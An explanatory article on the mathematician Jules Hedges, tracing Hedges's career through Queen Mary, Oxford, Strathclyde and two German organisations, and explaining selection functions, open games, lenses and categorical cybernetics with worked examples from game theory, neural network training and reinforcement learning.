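# Jules Hedges: from selection functions to categorical cybernetics

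## Who is Jules Hedges, and what posts led to Strathclyde?

Jules Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist in Glasgow who helped found compositional game theory, a way of building models of strategic behaviour out of reusable parts. A game here is any situation in which several players each make a choice and the choices together determine each player's payoff. *Compositional game theory* (Hedges, 2018) uses the penalty shootout as an example. The kicker and the goalkeeper each pick left or right. If the picks differ, the kicker gets +1 and the keeper −1; if they match, the kicker gets −1 and the keeper +1. No fixed pair of picks is stable, because one player would always have done better by switching. If both pick at random with even odds, the picks match half the time and neither player can change that alone, so each has an average payoff of zero whichever side they choose. These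 strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing theirs alone.

The word "compositional" points to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes join. A category has objects and processes (called morphisms) that lead from one object to another. A process from X to Y and a process from Y to Z compose into a single process from X to Z. With three in a row, it makes no difference which pair we join first, and every object has a process that leaves it unchanged. Computer programs also compose. A program that splits a text into words, followed by one that counts words, is itself a program, and anyone who knows what the two parts do knows what the whole does. Games as economists normally write them down have no such rule. Hedges (2016) says in *Towards compositional game theory* that this difference is why programmers can build fairly robust systems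 of millions of lines, while nobody can work with a game-theoretic model of comparable size.

### From Queen Mary to Glasgow

*Towards compositional game theory* was Hedges's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, signed on 25 April 2016 after about three and a half years of work. Paulo Oliva supervised it, with Edmund Robinson as second supervisor, and EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, funded it. Oliva and Martín Escardó had already developed a theory of games based on selection functions, which take a function from choices to outcomes and return a choice. Hedges extended that theory and then introduced open games, which are pieces of games that can be joined together. Most of the later work builds on open games.

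The thesis is unusually frank about where its author stood. Category theorists, Hedges wrote, "will be able to tell that I am not a category theorist". Hedges also admitted to still getting over two habits of computer scientists who write about games: forgetting that game theory is a large research area within economics, and taking it for the whole of economics. Another remark looks forward to work that Hedges took up much later. Mathematicians, Hedges expected, would have to change how they write, because proofs that only people have checked are unacceptably unreliable beside proofs that a machine has checked. (Hedges had checked the thesis's own proofs by hand.)

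Hedges's contact with the University of Strathclyde, in Glasgow, began before Hedges finished the doctorate. The university's Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group uses mathematics to understand computation and design programming languages, according to Strathclyde's *Mathematically structured programming*. Hedges visited the group for five days in August 2015 and again in September 2016, according to its *Older news*. Viktor Winschel, one of Hedges's two closest collaborators on the thesis, visited for a week in October 2015. The group held the first Open Games Workshop in July 2017.

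By September 2018 Hedges was at Oxford, and gave the talk with the penalty shootout while there. Hedges also held a grant at Oxford from UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the state body that funds British research), titled *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling*. UKRI's record lists Oxford's computer science department as the host, and the university's project page names Hedges as principal investigator, so the grant was Hedges's own rather than a senior colleague's.

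The later work can be judged against the aims of the proposal. Economies have layers, from agents to households to markets, and the project aimed to let modellers build each layer directly from existing models of the layer below. Economists could work with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them, without learning the underlying theory. Smart energy grids were to be the running example, used to test continually whether the method was useful in practice. The planned impacts ranged roughly in scale from teaching software to models of corporate mergers and economic shocks, which involve many markets at once. Near the top of that range was a model of a whole country's energy sector, assembled from models of its parts, that could predict the consequences of policy. UKRI lists four papers from 2018 under the grant, including "Compositional Game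 Theory", the founding paper on open games. The economic impact Hedges eventually reported was instead a company that models blockchains.

Hedges moved from Oxford to the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, and was affiliated with it in April 2020 when presenting *Open games: the long road to practical applications* (Hedges, 2020) to an online seminar on applied category theory. Hedges promised to report on both failures and successes in getting real benefits out of categories. The topics included the state of the software tools and the "sociological aspects of working with economics".

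Hedges joined the MSP group on 1 September 2020, the same day as the computer scientist Glynn Winskel. By the end of the month, Neil Ghani, a professor in the group, was giving newcomers weekly tutorials on open games. Matteo Capucci, Eigil Rischel and André Videla began doctorates there on 1 October; Bruno Gavranović had started his a year earlier. In *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2023) recalls that Hedges coined the term "categorical cybernetics" in 2019 and moved to Glasgow the following year, as Capucci did, while Gavranović was already working there on categorical machine learning. The department now had researchers working on both games and learning.

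### The present role

In November 2025, Jules Hedges's staff page at the University of Strathclyde listed the title "Strathclyde Chancellor's Fellow". A short Foresight Institute biography instead lists "lecturer in computer science". These are very probably the same job. The MSP group announced Vikraman Choudhury, who joined in December 2025, as a "Chancellor's Fellow/Lecturer", which suggests that the fellowship is a form of lectureship.

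What Hedges does from day to day is a separate matter, and here the evidence points outside the university. The mathematician John Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, listed Hedges in February 2025 among the people working for the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, or GLAIVE. This is a non-profit company that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Ghani and Videla were on the same list, as were Dylan Braithwaite, Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs. Baez had heard that they were designing type theories and programming languages on categorical lines. (A type theory is a formal language whose rules prevent a programmer from joining pieces that do not fit.)

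ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funded GLAIVE through a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. GLAIVE's project was a type theory that would let programmers express categorical constructions that existing languages cannot. Master and Mihejevs led it, with Videla and Braithwaite on the team. Hedges was not a named member. By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed the project as closed.

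In December 2025, Choudhury (2025) advertised PhD positions at MSP in *Funded PhD positions in MSP Strathclyde, UK*, a post on a discussion server for category theorists. Baez asked who in the group now cared about categories. Of Hedges, Master and Mihejevs, Baez wrote that "it seems they've left, essentially, to work on AI", adding that Hedges was still supervising a student. Hedges replied nine minutes later that nearly everyone in the group does some serious category theory, but did not dispute the remark about leaving. Choudhury then wrote that those who had left were still friends of the group and sometimes around in the department.

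The remark was offhand, and although Hedges did not correct it, it is weaker evidence than an employment record. Still, it agrees with what Baez had written ten months earlier, and it is compatible with the staff page, since a fellow can keep a title and a student while working mostly elsewhere. Hedges most likely still had the Strathclyde fellowship at the end of 2025 but did most research outside the group.

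### Collaborators, students and grants

Hedges has published some papers alone, including "The game semantics of game theory" (2020), but much of the work is joint, and the co-authors vary roughly by topic. Oliva worked with Hedges early on, on selection functions. The economists Winschel and Philipp Zahn, whom Hedges thanked in the thesis as the closest collaborators, wrote "Compositional Game Theory" with Hedges and Ghani. The MSP group still recommends it as the main paper in *Open Games*, alongside four recorded lectures and a software implementation by Hedges.

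Zahn has remained Hedges's most regular collaborator on games. In 2023 Joe Bolt, Hedges and Zahn published "Bayesian open games", on players who are uncertain about one another. The same year Seth Frey, Hedges, Joshua Tan and Zahn published "Composing games into complex institutions" in *PLoS ONE*, which extended the method towards political and social science. Bolt had written an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (2021), and a library catalogue lists Hedges as the other contributor.

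Hedges, Capucci, Gavranović and Rischel widened the subject from games to systems that learn. They wrote "Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics" for the 2021 Applied Category Theory conference. Hedges had meanwhile applied open games to players on a network with Elena Di Lavore and Paweł Sobociński. He later studied value iteration, a standard method for finding the best action in each state of a changing system, with Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto, another doctoral student at MSP.

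Funded studentships account for most of the grants at Strathclyde. Going by the University of Strathclyde's list of projects, Hedges is principal investigator on these:

- Dylan Braithwaite's doctorate on Bayesian inference (the updating of beliefs on evidence) for complex systems, which began in January 2021. It is an "industrial CASE" award, a scheme in which a partner outside the university shares the cost of a student. Here the partner is the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg is co-investigator.
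- A studentship on "compositional free energy", from January 2024 to January 2027, with money from Verses, a company whose chief scientist is the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy in Friston's sense is a quantity that falls as a system's internal model comes to fit what the system observes.

The roles were reversed for Capucci's doctorate, from 2020 to 2024, with Nordvall Forsberg as principal investigator and Hedges as co-investigator. The most recent student mentioned in the group's news is Fiona Blackett, who started a doctorate with Hedges in January 2025. By July 2026 Blackett had a conference paper with Choudhury and a third author.

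Hedges also helped organise Applied Category Theory 2022, the fifth meeting of the field's international conference, which the MSP group held from 18 to 22 July. The paper on value iteration appeared in the conference proceedings.

### The institute and the company

Hedges co-founded two organisations in Germany, 20squares and the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics. Hedges reported to UKRI that 20squares dates from the beginning of 2023 and the institute from the beginning of 2024. 20squares is a UG, a German limited company that needs very little starting capital, and the institute is a gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status.

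The CyberCat Institute had its name before it legally existed. An informal network of researchers formed in 2022 under the short name CyberCat, and in May of that year the institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022) was written on behalf of "founders of the CyberCat Institute". They created it partly because they thought people from different disciplines could work together more easily there than in a university.

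20squares grew out of the Open Game Engine, software for writing down and analysing games as open games. The company does economic modelling and applied mechanism design for blockchains. Mechanism design is game theory in reverse. The designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. Blockchains suit it well because a blockchain's rules are software that the designers write themselves. In March 2025, the CyberCat Institute (2025) described 20squares as fully operational, independent and profitable, and said the company had provided seed money for the institute.

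The institute coordinates basic research among the network's members, including funding applications, and incubates companies that might come out of that research. Each new company becomes a separate legal entity because the founders wanted to avoid the usual troubles of moving technology out of universities and to keep administration light. They also believe that for-profit companies are the best way to show that the mathematics has economic value.

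Two more technologies reached the start-up stage in 2024. An engine for dynamic pricing, which adjusts prices to demand, won an international airline as a client, and a new approach to quantum cryptography attracted venture capital. The CyberCat Institute named neither the airline nor the investors. In 2025 it planned to spin off one or two technologies a year, with compositional machine learning and mechanism design next, and to become a fully staffed organisation with its own conferences and periodicals.

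A commercial success in blockchain modelling is evidence that open games are useful to someone. It is weaker evidence for the Oxford proposal's larger aim that economists would build models of whole markets from standard parts, because a firm can succeed with a few skilled modellers working on a narrow class of problems.

The CyberCat Institute describes its work as research and open source software, chiefly in machine learning and economic theory. By August 2026 it had added a new headline to its website, "Governance and control for the age of AI", and said its mission was to develop theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions. The posts below the headline were still mostly about its older interests, including economic modelling, reinforcement learning and, in one series, the design of a programming language for processes that run both forwards and backwards.

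## What are selection functions and open games?

Hedges's early research built on the selection functions of Escardó and Oliva. If X is the set of choices and R the set of outcomes, a selection function is a map of type

(X → R) → X

The part in brackets describes a decision by giving the outcome in R that would follow from each choice in X. The last X is the choice the selection function returns. Suppose X contains the flights between two cities, and the bracketed function gives the price of each. If a traveller cares only about price, their selection function returns a cheapest flight. When outcomes are payoffs and the selection function returns a choice with the highest payoff, mathematicians write it arg max.

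Escardó and Oliva came to this from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion and Backward Induction* (2010), they explained bar recursion, a method of computation from that field, as a general form of backward induction. Backward induction is the usual way to solve a game in which players take turns. You find the last player's best move in every situation that player could face, then treat those moves as known and do the same for the player before.

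### A game solved from the end

In an example game, one firm (the incumbent) is alone in a market that a second firm (the entrant) might enter. The entrant picks In or Out. The incumbent sees this and picks Fight or Accommodate. Each cell gives the entrant's payoff first.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **In** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |

Write q for this table, ε for the entrant's selection function and δ for the incumbent's. Each is arg max on that player's own payoff. Escardó and Oliva's product joins the two into one selection function for pairs of moves. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, write it as

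(ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, f(a)), where

f(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y))

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, f(x)))

Here y ↦ q(x, y) means the function that sends each y to q(x, y). The function f gives the incumbent's reply to each move. After In, the incumbent compares 0 with 1 and accommodates. After Out, it compares 3 with 2 and fights. The entrant makes its choice, a, anticipating those replies. In leads to Accommodate and a payoff of 2, while Out leads to Fight and a payoff of 1, so the entrant goes in. The product therefore returns In-Accommodate.

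With more players, the product gives the moves of a subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is also best in situations that never come up. The method also works for games with infinitely many rounds if payoffs depend continuously on the moves. Bolt and colleagues quote a textbook that denies this.

An ordinary selection function returns one choice, so when a player is indifferent between moves, the product finds one equilibrium play and misses any others. Selection functions can instead return sets of choices, but Bolt and colleagues proved that no version of the product then gives exactly the plays of all subgame perfect equilibria. Suppose the first player can take 0 for certain, or make a risky move after which an indifferent second player decides whether the first gets 1 or −1. Either first move can be optimal, depending on how the second player breaks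 the tie. But the product has to merge 1 and −1 into a single payoff before the first player chooses, so it rules out the safe move if it uses 1 and the risky move if it uses −1.

### Players who want to be on the winning side

Escardó and Oliva had studied games in which players take turns. In *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013), Hedges extended the idea to players who move at the same time. The paper also generalised Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

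Hedges, Oliva, Evguenia Shprits, Winschel and Zahn then applied selection functions to economics. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015), they object to the common assumption that people care only about the final outcomes of their decisions. A selection function takes the whole function from choices to outcomes as its input, so it can also reflect how an outcome comes about. It can describe someone who turns down the largest sum of money because the way to get it is illicit, or someone who always takes the second-best option.

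Their companion paper *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015; an early version of "Selection equilibria of higher-order games") gives an example in which three judges vote for A or B and the majority wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 each want to vote for the winner, whoever it is. Let p be the function that sends a judge's vote to the resulting winner, with the other two votes fixed. The selection function for judges 2 and 3 returns the fixpoints of p, the votes x for which p(x) = x. If there are none, any vote is acceptable.

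Suppose the votes are A, A and B. Judge 3 faces a function that sends either vote to A, because the other two judges have already settled the result. Its only fixpoint is A, and judge 3 voted B, so this is not an equilibrium. Four of the eight possible combinations of votes are equilibria, the ones in which judges 2 and 3 vote alike.

Hedges and colleagues show that a payoff table can produce the same four if the modeller gives every judge a payoff for each of the eight ways to vote. Payoffs can therefore describe this game as well as selection functions can, but selection functions save the modeller from working out each payoff by hand. With 20 judges, there would be more than a million ways to vote. Selection functions also let anyone who reads the model see what the judges want.

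### Why whole games do not join

Selection functions describe players, but building a large game out of smaller ones requires something more. The type of selection function also varied with the type of game. According to *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018), the theory of games with turns mostly used selection functions that return one choice, while the theory of simultaneous games needed ones that return a set.

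In "Compositional Game Theory", Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and Zahn use the prisoner's dilemma to explain the deeper difficulty, which is that the equilibria of a large game are not simply those of its parts put together. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A single agent choosing both moves would cooperate. If the two players repeat the game forever, cooperation can also become an equilibrium.

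The entry game shows a more basic obstacle. A game in the textbook sense includes its payoffs. If we cut the entry game in two, the entrant's half is not yet a game, because In has no payoff until somebody specifies what the incumbent will do.

### What an open game contains

Open games are a way to describe such halves. An open game takes in an observation from a set X and puts out a move from a set Y. A payoff from a set R then comes back, and the open game may hand something from a set S to whatever came before it. In symbols it is G : (X, S) → (Y, R), and it has four parts:

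- a set Σ of strategies, where one element of Σ covers all the players inside;
- a play map, Σ × X → Y, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move;
- a coplay map, Σ × X × R → S, which passes payoffs back;
- a best-response relation on Σ for every context.

A context for an open game is a pair (x, k), where x is the observation the game starts from and k : Y → R gives the payoff each move would bring. In a given context, the best-response relation links a strategy σ to σ′ when every player's part of σ′ is a best reply to the others playing σ. A strategy that the relation links to itself is an equilibrium in that context.

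The coplay map is the least familiar part. Ghani and colleagues illustrate it with someone who gives a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne. The friend deals with the shops and hands back a bottle, which is the first person's payoff. For any fixed strategy, the play and coplay maps together form a lens, a pair of maps in which one carries information forward and the other carries a response back.

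The simplest open game that involves a choice is a single decision. A strategy is a function from observations to moves, and it is a best response in the context (x, k) if its move at x maximises k. Its moves at other observations don't affect whether it is a best response.

Two open games G and H join in sequence when the output side of G matches the input side of H. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ). Moves run forward from G to H, and payoffs run back from H to G. In the context (x, k), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) on two conditions:

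- σ′ is a best response to σ for G in the context (x, k′), where k′(y) is the payoff that H would pass back if it started from y and its players used τ;
- τ′ is a best response to τ for H in the context (y, k), where y is the move that σ gives at x.

When two games are played side by side, their strategies again pair up, and so do their observations, moves and payoffs. Holding the other game's move fixed gives each game its context. Under both rules, every player takes the others' strategies as given, as Nash equilibrium requires.

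For these rules to make open games the morphisms of a category, Ghani and colleagues have to treat two games as the same whenever their strategies match one to one and behave alike. They point out that this has the odd effect of making the prisoner's dilemma equal to a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers. They call this a technical consequence, which a more elaborate kind of category would avoid.

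### The entry game in two pieces

The entrant's open game G observes nothing, puts out In or Out, and gets back a number. The incumbent's open game H takes in that move and puts out both moves. Two payoffs come back to H. Its coplay map passes the entrant's payoff on to G, and its best-response relation uses only the incumbent's. Join G and H in sequence, supply the table q as the context, and (σ, τ) is an equilibrium when

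σ maximises the entrant's payoff in q(x, τ(x)) over the moves x, and

τ(σ) maximises the incumbent's payoff in q(σ, y) over the moves y.

Now suppose that the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight whatever happens. The entrant would earn 0 from In and 1 from Out, so Out is best. The incumbent's game starts from Out, where it earns 3 from Fight and 2 from Accommodate, so it has no reason to switch either, and both conditions hold. If the entrant did go in, the incumbent would do better to accommodate, but the second condition covers only the move the entrant actually makes.

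There are eight combinations of strategies in all, and three are equilibria:

| Entrant | Incumbent after In | Incumbent after Out | Payoffs | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | Fight | 2, 1 | Yes |
| In | Accommodate | Accommodate | 2, 1 | No |
| Out | Fight | Fight | 1, 3 | No |

The product of selection functions finds only the first, because f has to be a best reply after every move. The 2018 definition uses Nash equilibrium, which Ghani and colleagues acknowledge is the weaker notion. An economist who wants to exclude equilibria that rely on empty threats will want the stronger notion, subgame perfect equilibrium. Hedges proved in the thesis that open games can also reproduce subgame perfect equilibria when players see all earlier moves.

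If the two firms choose at the same time, the modeller joins two decisions side by side. The same payoffs then give two equilibria, In-Accommodate and Out-Fight.

### Limits and replies

The penalty shootout has no equilibrium under the 2018 definition, because its players cannot randomise. *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, lists this among the "severe limitations" of the earlier work. Nothing in those games happens by chance, and every player knows everything relevant, including the others' payoffs. Real buyers and sellers rarely know that much. For example, a used-car dealer knows how good the car is, but the customer may not.

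The paper's remedy comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who modelled players' ignorance about a game as a chance event at its start. Each player sees part of the result and updates beliefs about the rest by Bayes' rule. A context for a Bayesian open game therefore includes a hidden state, together with the joint probabilities of that state and the player's observation. The mathematics was harder than expected, because simply replacing the functions in a lens with random ones breaks the rules of a category. The paper instead uses optics, which generalise lenses to random processes.

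Changing the foundations in this way meant proving all the basic results again. In *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally*, Atkey, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) complain that every variant requires this, even after a small change to the equilibrium condition, and that the work discourages people from trying new definitions. They were insiders who worked in the MSP group at Strathclyde, and Ghani was one of them. They propose assembling the definition itself from parts. A researcher chooses the maps that run forwards and backwards, attaches an equilibrium condition and then adds strategies. If each part passes certain local checks, a general theorem guarantees that the resulting games can be joined.

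Tohmé and Viglizzo (2023) would rather keep games closer to the form that economists know. In *A categorical representation of games*, they argue that compositionality is hard to achieve without "retrofitting" games with lenses and similar machinery. They make whole games the objects of a category. Each game becomes a network whose nodes are outcomes. For each player, one kind of link joins outcomes that the player can switch between alone, and another points towards the outcomes that the player prefers. A morphism maps one game's outcomes to another's and preserves both kinds of link.

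*The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (2020) also starts from whole games. Its game trees can be infinitely long, which Bayesian open games do not allow, but it has no equivalent of joining fragments, as the paper notes. These categories are better suited to comparing finished games, and they do not replace open games for building a market model from reusable pieces.

Exact equilibria often take too much computation to find, and Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, asks whether near-equilibria can be joined too. A choice is good to within ε if it would be best under some payoffs that differ from the real ones by at most ε. With ε = ½, the incumbent's choice of Fight after In qualifies, because raising the payoff of Fight from 0 to ½ and lowering that of Accommodate from 1 to ½ makes the two tie.

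When games with finitely many moves are played side by side, the near-equilibria of the whole are exactly the combinations of near-equilibria of the parts. For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only that every near-equilibrium of the whole splits into near-equilibria of the parts, and only when the coplay maps do not magnify differences in payoffs. Near-equilibria of the parts may not combine into one for the whole with the same ε, so errors can grow along a chain of games, although Ghani says they stay within a bound. This matters for the aim of modelling large economies, which contain many such chains.

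### Open games in practice

In a 2020 seminar talk about using open games on real problems, Hedges said that all but small examples were impossible to work out on paper. Hedges had therefore written software in Haskell, a programming language, and this grew into the open game engine. The user describes a game in a small special-purpose language and supplies a strategy for every player, and the program reports each player who could gain by changing strategy. At the time of the talk, it could check whether the supplied strategies were an equilibrium but could not find one itself, and it could not handle infinitely repeated games or choices from a continuous range.

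That left a narrow range of suitable problems. If a game is too small, it doesn't need such elaborate tools, and if it is too big, nobody can guess an equilibrium to check. Hedges conceded that there might be nothing in between. One attempt with Zahn, on an auction followed by a resale market, failed partly for this reason. The standard model also used continuous bids, and Zahn wanted results for whole families of auctions, which Hedges said was beyond "my programming ability".

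A model of ecological collapse, made with Wolfram Barfuss, went better. The software's answers matched those of an existing program. But 200 rounds of calculation made one variable grow to about five gigabytes and, in Hedges's words, "almost melted my laptop".

The project also had social difficulties. Hedges told the seminar that economics journals would not publish the work and that the project had not been worth the effort for the collaborators. Hedges did see a possible but risky use for it in business, and 20squares later took that route.

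The talk's main worked example was irrigation, which *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) develops in full. The example draws on studies by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others of how farmers in Nepal share water. Three farmers sit along a channel that starts with 10 units of water. Each can "crack" the gate open and take a modest share, or "flood" the field. When all three crack their gates, the engine lists all three as having a reason to switch, because each gets 2 units and could get 5 by flooding. When all three flood, the list is empty, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The list is also empty if the first two flood and the last cracks the gate, because no water reaches the last farmer.

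Frey and colleagues then add a monitor, who takes a fifth of the farmers' water as pay and penalises flooding. The engine now finds it stable for the monitor to work and all three farmers to crack their gates. If the third farmer floods, that farmer gets 0.5 instead of 1.6. After trying several schemes, they conclude that no single mechanism makes equal shares stable and that a careful combination is needed. They add that this holds for one season, whereas real farmers face the same choice every year.

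The open game is easier to modify here than a payoff table. A table for three farmers has 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs. Adding a monitor doubles the outcomes to 16, and changing the cost of monitoring changes the payoffs in 8 of them. In the open game, adding the monitor means adding two boxes and some wires to the diagram. Frey and colleagues claim little beyond this convenience. They offer no new equilibria and no faster way to find the known ones, and they accept that open games overcome no formal limitation of classical game theory, broadly understood.

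## What is categorical cybernetics?

Categorical cybernetics uses category theory to describe systems that act, receive feedback and adjust. It grew out of the link between open games and lenses, which programmers already used to read and change one part of a larger piece of data. *Coherence for lenses and open games* (2017) records that the computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons noticed this link.

*Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) calls this link a "surprising connection" and uses lenses to define maps between open games. These maps yield a solution concept that covers both Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. Hedges demonstrates it on a market entry game like the one in the previous section.

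### Lenses and how they join

A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions:

v : X → Y

u : X × R → S

Here v is the forward function and u is the backward function, which takes the original input and a response. In a typical program, X and S might both be the set of customer records, and Y and R the set of addresses. Then v reads the address from a record, while u takes an old record and a new address and returns the updated record. In an open game with a fixed strategy, v is the play map and u is the coplay map.

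Suppose a second lens (v′, u′) does the same for the postcode within an address. The two join into a lens from records to postcodes:

forward: x ↦ v′(v(x))

back: (x, q) ↦ u(x, u′(v(x), q))

To put a new postcode q into the record x, the joined lens reads the address v(x), uses u′ to change its postcode, and uses u to put the changed address back into the record. Payoffs pass back through a chain of open games by the same formula.

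The context of an open game also consists of lenses. The starting observation is a lens from a pair of one-element sets, and the payoff function is a lens to that pair. Placing a game in its context is therefore another case of joining lenses.

The backward formula uses v(x) a second time, and if v involves a coin toss, the second toss may differ from the first. Random processes therefore need optics, in which the forward pass stores what happened in a memory for the backward pass to use. In *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning*, Rodríguez Sakamoto (2025) explains that a random output is correlated with the input, and that the rule for joining lenses loses this correlation.

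### From games to systems that learn

The definition of a lens does not involve players or payoffs. A neural network in training also has a forward pass, which makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which carries corrections. The subtitle of Davidad Dalrymple's unpublished 2019 note, "Dioptics", describes it as a common generalisation of open games and gradient-based learners. Capucci dates Hedges's term to the same year.

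Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Rischel (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, worked out a general theory. They start with parametrised morphisms, processes with an extra input that an agent or a learning rule controls. If f takes a parameter m and an input x, and g takes a parameter n and the output of f, the joined process is

(n, m, x) ↦ g(n, f(m, x))

It keeps both parameters. A network with two layers has the weights of both layers as its parameter, just as two joined open games have a pair of strategies.

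They then add parameters to optics. A parametrised optic exchanges information with its surroundings, as any optic does, and also with a controller. The controller supplies the parameter on the way forward and receives feedback of its own on the way back.

The smallest neural network multiplies its input by a single weight w. With w = 3 and an input of 2, the network predicts 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the backward pass starts from an error of −4. It sends −4 × 2 = −8 to the controller as the gradient for the weight, and −4 × 3 = −12 to whatever produced the input. The controller here is gradient descent, which subtracts a fraction of the gradient from the weight. If the fraction is 0.1, the weight becomes 3.8 and the prediction for the same input becomes 7.6.

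An open game has the same connections:

| | Neural network in training | Open game |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Weights | Strategies |
| Forward pass | Prediction | Moves |
| Feedback to the controller | Gradient for each weight | Payoff for each player |
| What the controller does | Takes a small step to reduce the loss | Checks whether another choice would have been better |

They differ in the last row. Gradient descent needs only the gradient at the current weights, and it is itself a lens whose forward map passes the weights on unchanged and whose backward map adjusts them. Training therefore needs only parametrised optics. But a player in classical game theory has to know what payoff every other choice would have brought, which can't be determined from a single payoff.

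Capucci and colleagues supply this with selection relations, a version of selection functions that can accept several choices. A selection relation consists of pairs (x, k), where k gives the outcome of every possible choice and x is a choice the player would accept given k. For two players, a rule called the Nash product counts a pair of choices as accepted if each player accepts their own choice while the other's stays fixed. When both players maximise their payoffs, the accepted pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises.

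This also separates players from decisions, which the earlier open games did not distinguish. In the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller can keep the two decisions and the payoff table and change only who makes the decisions. Two players who each maximise their own payoff defect, while one player who makes both decisions and maximises the sum of the payoffs cooperates.

The same device works on neural networks. A generative adversarial network contains a generator, which produces artificial images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator appears twice, once for each source of images, and copying the same weights to both places makes them one player. Both networks receive the same training signal, but the generator moves down the gradient and the discriminator moves up. Capucci and colleagues present this as the first categorical account of such networks.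 The two networks have conflicting goals, like players in a game, but they adjust in small steps without any check for an equilibrium.

### Value iteration in numbers

In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) turned to Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes decisions one after another. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to a next state, possibly at random. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted.

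Take two states, A and B. In A, staying pays 0 and moving to B pays 1. In B the agent can only stay, which pays 2. The discount is 0.5, so a reward one step later counts half as much. Value iteration starts by guessing that both states are worth 0, then repeatedly improves the guess:

| Update | Staying in A | Moving from A | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
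| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each update has two parts. The agent compares the two options in A and picks the better one, an operation called arg max. This choice determines the policy, which is the rule for what to do in each state. Here the policy is to move from A and stay in B.

The rest of the update is an optic. Its forward pass takes the current state to the next, which is always B. Its backward pass takes the value v of that next state and returns 1 + 0.5v for A or 2 + 0.5v for B. Joining this optic to the old values gives the new ones, and each further copy adds a step at the start of the plan. Three copies in a row give A the value 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, as in the table.

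The optics do not improve the policy. If the agent always stays in A, joining more optics moves the values toward (0, 4), which is correct for that bad policy. The agent switches to moving only when it compares its actions in A again and finds that staying is worth 0 and moving is worth 3. Policy iteration, another classic algorithm, lets the values settle in this way before each comparison.

The 2022 paper keeps the choice of action outside the optics but does not settle whether this is necessary. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) say in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* that it is. We can see why in the example, where the forward pass goes to one next state and the backward pass brings back one value, but arg max has to compare the values that follow from every action. Like selection functions, it needs the whole function from choices to outcomes.

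The idea dates from around 2016, when Hedges discussed it with Winschel and Zahn. They dropped a planned section on it from an earlier paper, partly for lack of space. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also recall that the idea was "quite uninteresting" until researchers knew how to handle random transitions with optics.

### Learning without a model

Value iteration assumes that the agent already knows all rewards and transitions, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent has to find them out by acting. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto conceded in 2022 that their treatment of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, no longer made essential use of optics. The 2024 paper was their attempt to fix this.

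Its central device is a "model lens". The forward map turns what the agent has learned into a policy, and the backward map turns experience into a change in what it has learned. In the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Suppose it moves from A to B, receives a reward of 1, and has an estimate of 2 for staying in B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the backward map gives a target of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the entry "move from A". If that entry was 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, it rises to 1.

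Several families of methods differ only in what enters the backward map:

| Method | Experience it receives | Uses its own current estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming, including value iteration | None, since the model is already complete | Yes |
| Monte Carlo | All the rewards that followed an action | No |
| SARSA | One step, plus the action taken next | Yes |
| Q-learning | One step | Yes |

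SARSA and Q-learning look nearly alike in the table but can learn different values. Suppose the agent stays in A twice in a row, and it currently values staying at 0 and moving at 2. SARSA uses the action the agent took next, so its target is 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value, so its target is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the diagrams, Q-learning has a second policy inside the model, separate from the one the agent acts on.

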